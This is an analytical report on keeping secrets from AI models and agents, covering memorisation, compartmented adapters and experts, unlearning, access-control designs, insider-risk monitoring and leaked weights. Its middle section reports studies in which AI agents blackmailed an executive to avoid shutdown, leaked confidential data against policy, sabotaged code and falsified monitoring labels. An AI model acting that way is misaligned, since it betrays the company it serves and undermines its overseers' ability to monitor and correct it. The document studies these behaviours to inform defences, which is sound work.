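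As the researchers added more random text, the total stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, or weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 in a different set-up.

A two-page internal memo has about 6,000 characters. Good language models can compress English to roughly one bit per character, so storing the memo would take

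6,000 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 1,700 parameters.

The hundred-character training recipe would need about 28 parameters. A model with a trillion parameters could hold nearly 600 million such memos, or about 130 million if it stored 0.8 bits per parameter.

This is a very large extrapolation. The capacity tests used models with at most about 20 million parameters, and a trillion-parameter model is 50,000 times larger. The test models also had to store only random text, while a commercial model has to store what it learns from trillions of words of public writing as well. The calculation shows only that a company can't rely on its model being too full to hold the company's secrets.

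### What models repeat

A model with room for a memo may not store it. When Morris and colleagues trained models on enough real text without duplicates, the models completed passages from their training data no more often than passages they had never seen. A memo that appears once among trillions of words is therefore probably fairly safe.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on public text into which they had inserted book passages, made-up biographies and exam questions, up to 256 times each. The models memorised a text better the more often it appeared relative to the size of the whole training set. By the end of training, their memory of texts that appeared only in the first quarter had faded, and they remembered texts from the last quarter best. Models that saw only paraphrases of a biography still learned its facts, and after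 many repeats the larger model was better at recalling them from just the person's name.

Fine-tuning a finished model on company documents goes against all of these findings, because the documents come last in training, they make up a small training set, and eight people may have described the same recipe in dozens of messages.

How much a model memorises also depends heavily on the kind of text. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, fine-tuned a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a million passages, showing it each one once. Given the start of a passage, the model continued it word for word in 0.015% of cases for ordinary web text, but in 4.6% of cases for emails from the energy company Enron. Many of the email passages it reproduced are probably signatures and disclaimers, since repeated and templated text is easy to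 memorise. Memorisation also rose with model size. According to the paper's fitted curves, a model ten times larger would repeat between 2.5 and 7 times as many passages.

They also trained a classifier to predict, before any fine-tuning, which passages a model would memorise. The 1% of passages it rated riskiest included over 90% of the memorised web text but less than 10% of the memorised chatbot conversations. The records of an AI company's agents' work look more like the conversations, so the classifier would probably miss most of what a model memorised from them.

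Commercial models can also repeat long texts. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered nearly all of two copyrighted books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, despite its safeguards. Most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. Famous books probably appear in training data many times, so these results are little help in predicting whether a model would repeat a memo that appears once. But they show that a model's refusal to repeat a text is weak evidence that it hasn't stored the text.

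### The training method matters

The recipe is much shorter than a book, and a rival would be satisfied with a paraphrase. In the closest test, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) planted random eight-digit identifiers in the data for fine-tuning a small model (*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*). Each identifier contains 26.4 bits, so someone who knows nothing about it faces about 90 million possibilities. The table converts the bits the model stored into the number of equally likely identifiers that would remain.

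| Times the secret appeared in the data | Bits stored | Possibilities left, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4 million |
| 4 | 18.9 | 180 |
| 16 | 23.8 | 6 |

The model went through the data three times, so it saw even the rarest secrets three times. It revealed little about secrets mentioned once in the data but almost everything about those mentioned sixteen times.

These figures are for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. Tan and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and is rewarded for good ones. The model stored none of the secrets this way, because it almost never guessed one and so never received a reward for doing so.

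If a company trains its next model on agent transcripts that contain the recipe, the model is likely to store it. Reinforcement learning that rewards agents for successful experiments might not store the recipe if the agents never see it. But Tan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning does store answers the model often produces, and an agent with the recipe in its context would often write it down. So reinforcement learning probably offers little protection if the company lets its agents read secrets during training.

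### Models built in compartments

A company could instead accept that weights store secrets, and control which weights it uses to answer each person. One way to do this is with adapters, small sets of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Tan and colleagues estimate that a typical adapter for a model with 7 billion parameters can hold at least 10 megabytes, enough for about 13,000 of the two-page memos.

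In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) trained one adapter for each security domain, which is much like a compartment. Software outside the model checks a user's credentials and switches on only the permitted adapter, so documents from other domains can't affect the answer. The team tested this with two models and five datasets, and measured whether an auditor could tell which adapter was active. The most sensitive check scored at least 0.99 on every dataset, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Putting the access rules in the model's instructions instead was ineffective.

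Adapters are harder to use when someone has access to more than one domain. On a set of factual questions, using the right adapter instead of a wrong one raised accuracy by about 50 percentage points. When Jayaraman and colleagues switched on two adapters at once, the adapters interfered with each other and the advantage fell to about 20 points. Training a new adapter on both domains' documents raised it to 59 points, but a company then needs an adapter for every combination of domains that its staff can access. For the imagined company with five compartments, that could mean 31 adapters, although they would take up far less storage than 31 full models. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that the costs of separate adapters grow with the number of roles.

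An adapter also does not protect secrets from the people allowed to use it. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) requires users to present a key, but anyone who steals the key can get the same information from the adapter as the key's owner.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) used larger removable parts. The model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of the model's sub-networks, called experts. Each data owner trains one expert on its own data alongside a frozen copy of a public model. Because every expert learns to work with the same public model, the experts can work with each other without being trained together. Whoever runs the finished model can leave out any expert without retraining.

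The average score on a broad set of tests rose from 42.4 for the public model to 52.4 with seven experts for data such as news, code and mathematics. That is a gain of about 24%, although the paper's headline figure is an average relative improvement of 41%. Leaving out the news expert made the model worse at writing news and barely affected unrelated tasks.

Separation lowered quality. In a smaller version with three such experts, the average score was 47.8, compared with 51.5 for a model trained on all the data together, with about twice the computing. Running the model also takes more computing, because several experts process each token. One version with three active experts needed 2.5 times as much as an ordinary model.

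Shi and colleagues also tried to recover 10,000 documents from the mathematics data. They recovered 0.7% from the combined model and 1.6% from a model trained on the mathematics data alone. A public model that had never seen the data still produced 0.1%, presumably because some mathematical text is very predictable. A leak of 0.7% would be 70 of the 10,000 documents, and how much that matters to a company might depend heavily on which documents they are.

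### Confining knowledge to one part of a model

Separate experts and adapters both depend on someone sorting the documents correctly. A recipe mentioned in an open bug report would end up in the public part of the model. Gradient routing may be less affected by such mistakes.

For each training example, an algorithm calculates a gradient, which specifies a small change to every weight. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to block some of these changes so that chosen data affects only a chosen region of the model. After training, a developer can remove what the model learned from that data by setting the weights in that region to zero.

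*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tested an improved version on a model with 254 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia, with the aim of removing its knowledge of biology. The method removed this knowledge more effectively than leaving the biology articles out of training, for the same loss of other knowledge. Articles on other subjects also contain some biology, and once part of the model had specialised in biology, much of this unlabelled material ended up there too. The method needed about 6% more computation to reach the same level of general knowledge.

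Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several modules that a developer can switch on separately for different users. At sizes up to 5 billion parameters, one model trained this way could approximate several models, each trained without a different category of dangerous knowledge. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, called the results preliminary. It had not used the method in any production model and wasn't sure it ever would. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes moving chosen knowledge into removable experts in an existing model, which could spare a company from training a new one.

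A company could keep one model with a module for each compartment, instead of 31 models. But these researchers wanted to remove broad subjects such as biology, while the data-ordering recipe is one sentence in a subject that every research agent needs to know well. It may be hard to confine the recipe to a module without also confining a lot of ordinary knowledge about training.

### Why deleting knowledge afterwards is less reliable

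If a company has already trained a secret into its model, it may try machine unlearning, which adjusts the finished model until it no longer shows the unwanted knowledge. Unlearning usually changes the model's output more than its stored knowledge. Shilov and colleagues cite studies in which the knowledge came back after more training, sometimes on unrelated tasks, or after someone rephrased a question.

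Their own experiment tested how easily unlearned knowledge can be restored. After a leading unlearning method had removed a model's biology knowledge, training on 13 million tokens of biology text restored it. This took 92 million tokens after gradient routing, and a model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million. By this measure, removing a prepared region was about as effective as leaving the biology articles out of training, and the unlearning method was much less effective.

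A secret may also survive in a model that seems to have forgotten it without anyone trying to delete it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning ChatGPT on new data led it to output pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training. This makes the fading that Wei and colleagues observed a little less reassuring.

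Other repairs have similar limits. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compared four ways to stop models from giving away personal data. Differential privacy sometimes reduced leaks the most, but it was unstable and often made the model less useful. Some methods applied after training balanced privacy and usefulness more consistently, but still left much room for improvement. For an important secret, it remains safer to retrain the model without it, or to remove an adapter or expert if the company put the secret in one beforehand.

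### Agents with secrets in their context

A secret kept out of a model's weights can still leak if it is put in the model's context. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) warn in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, a Microsoft paper, that adding retrieval to a fine-tuned model makes leaks more likely. An agent can leak a secret it has just read without having been trained on it, so whether the secret leaks depends on how the agent behaves.

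*CRMArena-Pro* (2025), a benchmark from the software company Salesforce, tests agents on sales and customer service work in a simulated business. Some requests are improper, such as asking for another customer's address or for the company's confidential rules on which sales leads to pursue. Without special instructions, the agents showed almost no awareness of confidentiality. Guidelines telling them to refuse such requests helped but often made them worse at their ordinary work. Even without those guidelines, the best agents completed only about 58% of tasks that took a single exchange and 35% of those that needed a longer conversation.

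Newer agents are much more capable, but they still face a trade-off between usefulness and privacy. *POLAR-Bench* (2026) scores agents on both while another party tries various strategies to extract private information from them. The average privacy score was 88 for housing tasks and 85 for travel, but only 73 for recruitment. Stronger models behaved more consistently across subjects than smaller ones.

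According to the benchmark, privacy suffers when sensitive details are closely tied to the task, as in recruitment. If so, secrets may be even harder to protect in research. An agent can book a flight without mentioning a passenger's illness, but it can hardly explain how to make training cheaper without discussing the training recipe.

The *CRMArena-Pro* guidelines also depend on the agent recognising an improper request. But the colleague in speech asks a proper question about her own training costs. To keep the secret, the agent would have to notice that the best answer contains something she isn't allowed to know, and then give her a worse answer without hinting at the reason. A test made up of forbidden questions doesn't measure this skill. A company would do better to keep the notes out of that agent's context than to rely on the agent to withhold them.

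### Corporate espionage in an invented company

Agents in these tests leak mostly because they are trying to help. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested whether agents would also deliberately harm their employer. It gave 16 models from several developers harmless business goals and control of email in fictional companies. Some models then learned that the company planned to replace them, or that its new strategy conflicted with their goal.

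In the best-known result, an agent discovered that the executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair, and two of the models blackmailed him over it in 96% of runs. In the espionage scenario, which is more relevant here, someone at another company claimed to share the agent's original goal and asked it for confidential military information. Company policy explicitly forbade sharing it, but every model tested sent the information at least some of the time.

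*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints passages from the study that attribute this behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion or error. According to these passages, Anthropic knew of no real deployment in which the behaviour had happened.

Critics objected that the set-up was contrived, and Anthropic acknowledged much of this. The scenarios left agents with few options besides failure or harm, and put the incriminating facts next to each other. The models may also have noticed that the scenarios were contrived. When Claude Opus 4 stated that the blackmail scenario was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs, compared with 6.5% when it stated that it was in a test. This could mean that models behave better when they suspect a test, so ordinary tests understate the danger. It could also mean that the model was partly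 responding to how the story was written.

The objection is a convincing reason not to use these rates to predict how often agents will betray a company on their own. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the risk of espionage, because a spy would create the situation on purpose. The agent in the espionage scenario leaked after receiving a message from an outsider, and anyone who can email an agent can try the same thing. A company can reduce this risk by blocking outside messages to agents that hold secrets.

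The problem persisted in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* presented four case studies of leading models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud, falsifying labels for AI monitoring and coaching whistleblowers. Four cases can't show whether such behaviour has become rarer since 2025. The falsified labels are especially worrying for a company that uses AI to check its agents' logs. The coaching of whistleblowers is harder to judge, because it is some evidence that agents could act as witnesses to wrongdoing, but a company trying to keep legitimate research secret might see it as a leak.

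Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, substantially reduced agentic misalignment by training models on documents discussing their specification (a developer's written account of how a model should behave) before the usual training in good conduct. This might help with deliberate betrayal, but an agent that leaks a secret by answering an honest question too fully may still be following its specification.

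### Traits that travel through unrelated data

Even if agents share no secrets, their outputs may pass on traits to models trained on those outputs. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They instructed one model to have a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it produce unrelated material, such as lists of numbers. A second model trained on the numbers sometimes became fond of cats too, although the data never mentioned them. The effect depended on both models having the same base model.

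*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect is a by-product of LoRA, a common method for training adapters. If so, the effect would be easier to avoid. The paper notes that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a smaller open model. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't check the LoRA explanation directly for the GPT models.

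Most of an AI company's agents are copies of the same model, so they meet the condition about a shared base model. If the company trains agents in one compartment on harmless-looking output from another, a filter that checks the text may detect nothing wrong. Under Denning's rule, the output would still carry the label of the compartment it came from, which is a good reason to label data by its origin as well as its content.

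However, the experiments transferred a general trait, such as a preference for cats, which is very different from a detailed training recipe. The effect probably threatens a company's checks on its agents more than it threatens its secrets. An unwanted trait could spread from research agents to the model that audits them, so that both fail together.

### From the laboratory to a company

A laboratory can measure how often an agent leaks once a secret and an unauthorised person meet in the same task. A company also needs to know how often they meet:

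leaks per day = tasks per day × share of tasks where they meet × chance of a leak when they do

Suppose 30,000 agents each do ten tasks a day, and an agent has a 10% chance of leaking a secret when a task involves both the secret and a recipient who shouldn't have it. If one task in 10,000 involves both, the company has about three leaks a day. If one in 100 does, it has about 300. A benchmark can estimate the 10%, but the share of such tasks depends on the company's own search index, access lists and habits. Improving those may be easier than making the model less likely to leak.

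Public experiments are also a poor guide to the largest models. Larger models memorise more, so experiments on small models may understate the danger, but large models also train on far more text, which dilutes the effect of any one document. A failed attempt to recover a secret doesn't prove that the secret isn't there, because someone may later find a better method. Recovering even one secret is much stronger evidence, because it shows that the barrier doesn't hold.

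The company could test for leaks by planting a different fake recipe in each compartment's notes and training data, then letting agents across the company do their normal work. If the training team's fake recipe turned up in an answer to the speech team, the company would know that information had crossed the boundary, and could trace whether it came through the weights, a notes file or the search index. The recipes would have to concern projects that nobody was going to run, or an agent trying to help might waste a lot of computing on one. Because the agents would be doing real work, they would have less reason to suspect a test than they would in an invented office.

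## How AI companies divide information among staff and agents

Evidence about how AI companies divide information internally comes from their published policies and from press reports that rely on unnamed staff. Companies describe their rules in some detail but say little about how well the rules work. Staff probably tell reporters more about restrictions that get in their way than about ones they hardly notice.

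### Tents at OpenAI

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had adopted "information tenting". The company must formally admit, or "read in", employees to a project before they may see its code and data or discuss it. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reproduces the opening of the story, which cites several people close to the company and mentions stricter vetting of staff. Other outlets retold the same story, adding detail but no independent confirmation.

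In 2024, OpenAI developed the reasoning model o1 under the codename Strawberry. According to McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in communal parts of the office. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that the rules kept information even from senior staff who weren't on the project.

OpenAI also restricted its connections to the internet, but accounts differ on how far it went. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) describes parts of the infrastructure as air-gapped, meaning physically separate from outside networks. It also describes a deny-by-default rule, under which a system can't reach the internet until somebody approves the connection. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* mentions only the approval rule. The difference matters because an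 agent behind an air gap can't send anything out, while an agent with even one approved connection could hide a training recipe in an ordinary-looking request.

The new rules made work harder. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times, adding that the company later gave more people access to the particular things they needed. City AM reports frustrated teams and slower collaboration, but nobody has published a measurement of these effects. One would expect the all-or-nothing complaint when each project has a single tent, because someone who needs one figure from Strawberry must either join the whole project or go without. OpenAI could make the tents smaller, but it would then have more access lists to maintain, and researchers would more often need something from outside their own tent.

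The clampdown sped up after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, training a model on another model's outputs to reproduce its abilities. DeepSeek had not responded when these reports appeared, and OpenAI said its security work was not a reaction to any specific incident. Tenting protects unpublished methods, but it would have done little against distillation, since a rival can collect a model's outputs as a customer.

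The Decoder also relayed reports that DeepSeek made its employees hand in their passports. Unlike tenting, which limits how many people know a secret, taking passports limits where those people can go.

### What developers publish about access

In 2023 Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat that he spent almost half his time thinking about how to protect the single file that held Claude's weights. The safety frameworks in force in late 2026 still cover weights in much more detail than research ideas.

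OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company encrypts unreleased weights, logs access to them and requires approval from more than one person. Employees who use the weights through software need authorisation, and the software limits how fast they can make requests. OpenAI also screens its staff, watches for unusual activity and runs models in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments, with outgoing connections restricted by default. The framework lists both the sandboxes and the staff screening under "insider threats". Its examples of critical assets are weights, training data and customer data. It doesn't list research methods, though they may well have similar protection.

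Some of these measures resemble those in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. METR's *Safety & Security Framework* (2025), a template based on that code, includes encrypted weights, limits on unmonitored internal access to them, and measures against insider threats. OpenAI wrote its own framework partly to comply with the code. Companies had already made similar promises voluntarily. In 2023, for example, Meta said it would restrict access to its unreleased frontier weights to people "whose job function requires" it.

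Anthropic announced comparable controls in May 2025 as part of a set of protections it calls ASL-3. They include two-party authorisation for access to weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company also revised the standard that month so that it no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. Previously, it had excluded only insiders who were both.

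Anthropic reasoned that the main danger from such a model was that many people might use it to make weapons. It thought they were more likely to do this by tricking the public version than by obtaining stolen weights, and that few employees would be capable of the theft. This argument is reasonable for weapons, but it doesn't apply to commercial secrets, because one thief is enough to give them to a rival. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which it could provide without ever planning to stop a sophisticated insider.

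Anthropic recommends a much stricter standard across the industry for AI that could replace a company's researchers. Even malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require strong internal compartments, controls or monitoring, but says it can't commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

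OpenAI doesn't name any class of insider that its security commitments exclude. That doesn't necessarily make the commitments broader, because it also doesn't name the attackers it expects to withstand. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised the same omission in another of the company's frameworks in 2025 and cited Anthropic's policy as the better model. A developer that publishes its exclusions looks weaker than one that doesn't, even if their defences are identical.

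Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) bases its recommended security for a model's weights on what the model can do. But the company may also judge its security adequate if it matches that of similar models, so if every developer's security were equally weak, they could all pass. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes a new "Security Level 2+" standard but objects that the framework relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders. If "2+" refers to RAND's scale, on which level three is the first that should stop a disgruntled employee, the new standard may not cover determined insiders.

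Anthropic made a small change in July 2026 that is the clearest published sign of compartments for information, as opposed to weights. It used to promise that all staff with regular clearance could see its unredacted risk reports, which assess the dangers of its models. It now promises the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, and everyone else with regular clearance gets a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information was sensitive enough to merit "greater internal compartmentalization", especially as the company grows.

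Anthropic also expects these 200 readers to object if the public version is misleading. They are a weaker safeguard if executives choose them, because the 200 most trusted employees might not include those most likely to object.

### Whose permissions an agent uses

When the colleague in speech asks the company's agent why her training runs cost so much, what happens depends on whose permissions the agent uses to open files, which none of these policies covers. There are three common designs.

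In one arrangement, an agent inherits the permissions of whoever is asking. Suppose a researcher who can't open the training team's notes asks an agent about her computing jobs. The agent presents her credentials to every system it opens, so its search leaves out those notes. It reads her logs and a general guide to the computing cluster, then tells her that her jobs leave a third of the chips idle, without revealing the training team's recipe.

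The agent may instead have its own identity, as a new employee would. For example, an administrator creates a "cost analyst" account and gives it access to the records it needs, including the training team's spending. The agent can then tell a colleague who lacks that access that the team's bills fell by a fifth just after the team changed the order of its data. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has less. The company can prevent it by allowing each access only if both the agent and the colleague have permission.

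The third possibility is a service account, which belongs to no particular person and may be shared by many programs. These accounts often have very broad access so that overnight jobs don't fail for lack of a permission. With that access, the agent's search ranks the training team's notes first because they best match the question, and the agent quotes the recipe. The access controls wouldn't prevent this, though an instruction to be discreet might.

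The designs also behave differently when circumstances change.

| Situation | Asker's permissions | Agent's own permissions | Shared service account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A job runs overnight and nobody is asking | It has no permissions to inherit | It uses what its owner approved | It can open almost anything |
| The colleague moves to another team | The agent's access changes with hers | Nothing changes until somebody edits the agent's lists | Nothing changes |
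| An investigator reads the access log | The log names her, but may not show whether she or the agent chose the file | The log names the agent, and her too if the system records both | The log names only the shared account |

### OpenAI's data agent

OpenAI has an agent that answers staff questions about the company's data. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes its access as "strictly pass-through", so employees can query only tables they already have permission to use. If someone lacks access, the agent tells them or falls back on other data they are allowed to see. It can also search Slack messages and company documents through a retrieval service that checks permissions.

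The agent reaches most of the company. In January 2026 the platform behind it held 70,000 datasets and had more than 3,500 internal users. By May it had 90,000 datasets and about 4,000 users, according to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent* (2026), which is based on an interview with Emma Tang, who runs the platform. Tang told VentureBeat that OpenAI had 5,000 employees at the time (*OpenAI's AI data agent, built by two engineers, now serves 4,000 employees*).

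Pass-through access is a good default, but it is only as strict as the permissions people already have. An employee might have had access to 10,000 tables for years and opened only 30 of them. Her agent can search all 10,000, so old permissions that did no harm when reading was slow may start to cause harm. Pass-through access also can't prevent her from combining permitted tables to learn something nobody meant her to know.

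Memory is a less obvious gap. When a user corrects the agent, or it discovers something useful, it offers to save the lesson either for that person or globally. This can make the agent much faster. In one example from Xu and colleagues, the agent took 82 seconds to answer a question with memory, but was still working on it after more than 22 minutes without memory. OpenAI chose the example, so the typical benefit may be smaller.

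The lessons can be revealing, though. One gave the agent the exact text that identified a particular experiment. If the training team saved a similar lesson about its data-ordering runs to global memory, the speech team's agent might learn that those runs existed. Xu and colleagues don't say whether a global memory keeps the permissions of the tables behind it. If it doesn't, an employee who clicks "save" is deciding to release information to the whole company, probably without realizing it.

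Some of OpenAI's agents also run unprompted. Every night the company's coding agent, Codex, reads the code that produces the data tables and writes descriptions of their contents to help the data agent find the right table. ByteByteGo mentions access checks on company documents but not on these descriptions. An employee who can't open a table might therefore learn what is in it, and a description such as "training cost by order of examples" would reveal much of the training recipe.

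Another Codex agent tests and installs updates to the platform's open-source software. By the time of the interview, it had run for three or four months without human involvement or an incident. Neither job can inherit an asker's permissions, so each must use its own account or a shared one, and OpenAI hasn't said which. The clean record is encouraging evidence of reliability but weaker evidence of secrecy, because an agent can read far more than it needs without causing anything engineers would count as an incident.

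People who approve an agent's work may have little time for each decision. Codex repairs faults that users report, and an engineer can now review and send out about a hundred fixes a day, which leaves less than five minutes for each over an eight-hour day. If a company required two people to approve each access request at that pace, they might catch an absurd request but would probably miss one that was merely unnecessary.

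### Nadella's case for treating models as insiders

OpenAI's data agent is trustworthy mainly because other software checks what it may open. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wants companies to apply that approach to every model. Engineers can trace a fault in traditional software to particular lines of code. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), he argues that nobody can trace a model's behaviour this way, yet companies give models their most sensitive data and let them take important actions. A company is still responsible for the results, whatever assurances its supplier gives.

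Nadella proposes treating models as insider risks. A model needn't be malicious to pose a risk, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised. Companies already know how to manage this risk with people. They verify identities, limit privileges, log activity and contain the damage a person could cause. For models, the controls must sit outside the model, where it can't tamper with them. Nadella traces this principle to the 1970s, when Bell and LaPadula were developing their security model.

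He also wants a model's reasoning to be readable, but doesn't think companies can depend on it, because what a model writes may not match what it is doing. Models can check one another, but then one opaque system may be watching another. So he wants companies to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it", and no model to verify its own work. He asks for records that no model can alter, tests of the whole system under attack, an emergency stop for authorised people, and disclosure when something goes wrong.

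Microsoft would benefit commercially if companies followed this advice. ITPro's *A company should be able to use a model* points out that Nadella, whose company sells many AI products, had already warned in July that customers were giving AI suppliers too much of their own knowledge. But the engineering argument doesn't depend on his motives, and others have reached similar conclusions. Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind also plans for agents as possible insider threats.

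The comparison with employees works best for access. Companies don't give a new accountant every password because she seems honest, and passing safety tests is no better reason to give a model unrestricted access. The comparison also works for secrets that an employee or model has already learned. A door lock doesn't affect what an employee remembers, and if an instance's answer draws on something the model learned in training, Nadella's access log will show nothing unusual.

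The emergency stop is harder to transfer from employees to AI agents. Suspending an employee stops one person's work until the investigation ends, but suspending a model because one instance behaved suspiciously may stop thousands of other instances. At Anthropic, with about 30,000 agents on its main research platform, that could halt much of the company's research. Executives will be reluctant to cause that much disruption. A company could reduce it by stopping single instances first, then one compartment, and the whole model only if the fault seems to be in the weights.

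Using several different models, as Nadella recommends, is harder for AI developers than for other companies. A bank can buy one supplier's model to do a job and another's to check it. If OpenAI used Claude to check agents that work on its training methods, it might have to show its best secrets to a rival's model. It could instead run a model with publicly available weights on its own machines, but that model might be too weak to notice subtle misconduct. It could also use one of its own older models, which would keep the secrets inside the company but might share the newer model's flaws.

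Separating supply from authority is also awkward for a company that makes the model it uses. The bank and its supplier are different organisations with different interests, whereas an AI developer's own staff train the model and control access to it. The developer can separate the teams so that nobody who can change the model can also change its permissions or edit its logs, but the same chief executive will have authority over both teams.

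### Watching staff and agents together

Anthropic plans to make more use of logs than most employers could. Under a goal it calls "eyes on everything", it would collect records of all critical AI development in one place and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders. Anthropic ties this goal to when AI can replace its researchers or dramatically speed up progress, so the policy doesn't show how much of the system is already running.

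An AI that searches such records could help find leakers. If the data-ordering recipe appeared in a rival's paper, an investigator could ask the AI who had opened the training team's notes, who had asked agents about data order, and whose questions came closest to the published wording. Without the AI, this search might take an investigator weeks. But most of the people the AI identified would be innocent, since leakers are rare.

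Suppose five of 5,000 employees are leaking, and an AI monitor flags four of them but wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. It would flag 54 people, 50 of them innocent. Those 50 could face interviews, lost access and damage to their careers. The burden might also fall unevenly. City AM notes that fear of Chinese espionage has raised concerns about xenophobia in an industry where many engineers are of Asian descent.

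Wrongly suspecting an agent does less harm than wrongly suspecting an employee. A company can pause the agent, copy its context and run it again to see whether it repeats the behaviour, which it cannot do with a person. The company can therefore set its monitor to flag agents on much weaker evidence, but this produces many more alerts. If 30,000 agents each did ten tasks a day and the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of tasks, it would raise 3,000 false alarms a day.

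In practice a company can't monitor its agents without also monitoring its staff, who now do much of their work through agents. A complete log of the speech team's agents records what the team asked about, including questions nobody would have put in an email. It could also identify an employee who was preparing to report a safety problem. Anthropic promises anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation, but an employee who knows that AI reads everything may doubt that any report is anonymous.

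OpenAI's recent statements have focused on agents. In August 2026 the company said it had "universal monitoring" for risky actions across all agentic uses of its Astra models, including training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI tightens controls*, a news report reposted by US congressman Ted Lieu's office. Outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents in 2026, and the company has since widened that monitoring. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described sandboxes for models during research and close monitoring once staff start using them.

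### What outsiders can't see

The public accounts of tenting date from 2025 and don't mention agents. Outsiders don't know whether an OpenAI agent working for someone outside a tent can search the documents inside it, or whether the data agent covers tented projects at all. They also don't know how many agents at any of these companies run on shared service accounts, or how often an agent has given an employee information she wasn't allowed to see. The companies may not know how often that happens either, since an employee who gets a helpful answer has no reason to report it.

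Developers also publish little evidence that their controls work. OpenAI says it hires outsiders to attack its systems and assess its security. AI Lab Watch complained in 2025 that OpenAI didn't share the results and had declined in the past to disclose security incidents. A company has good reasons to keep the details of a successful attack private, at least until it has fixed the weakness. But if it publishes nothing afterwards either, outsiders can't tell a company that has had no incidents from one that hasn't noticed them.

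As a partial remedy, Anthropic lets outside reviewers read its risk reports with almost nothing removed and publish their opinion. It guarantees a full review only when a report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out a lot. Since July 2026, it can also give different sections to different reviewers, as long as someone reads each section. This protects Anthropic's secrets as a compartment does, but it has the same weakness. One reviewer might read that agents can search widely and another that the monitoring has gaps, and neither would learn that both are true of the same system.

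Reviewers could get around this if companies gave them a few basic numbers, such as how many people and agents can read the most sensitive compartment, what share of agents use service accounts, and how many planted secrets crossed a boundary in the last test. These figures would reveal almost nothing about training methods to a rival, though they might show a spy which company is easiest to steal from. It would therefore be safer for companies to give the exact numbers to reviewers and publish only whether the numbers are improving.

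## Reported leaks, thefts and unauthorised access

Until companies publish figures on leaks, outsiders mostly learn how secrets escape when a file appears on a public website, a prosecutor brings charges, or a company accuses a rival. The known cases are far too few to estimate a leak rate, but they show what got out, how, and through whose access.

### Weights that somebody passed on

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the files. Meta asked some websites to take copies down but defended its decision to share the models with researchers. Nobody has publicly established who first passed the files on, and there is no known criminal case.

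Meta had given each approved researcher a copy of the model's weights, so it then relied on their promises not to share them. It could have kept the weights on its own servers and let researchers use them through software, as RAND later advised. But many of those researchers needed the weights themselves to study the model's internals.

A model from the French company Mistral leaked in a similar way in January 2024. An anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, soon confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older model. The copy carried a watermark, which might have helped Mistral trace it. Mensch responded mildly in public, suggesting that the uploader credit Mistral.

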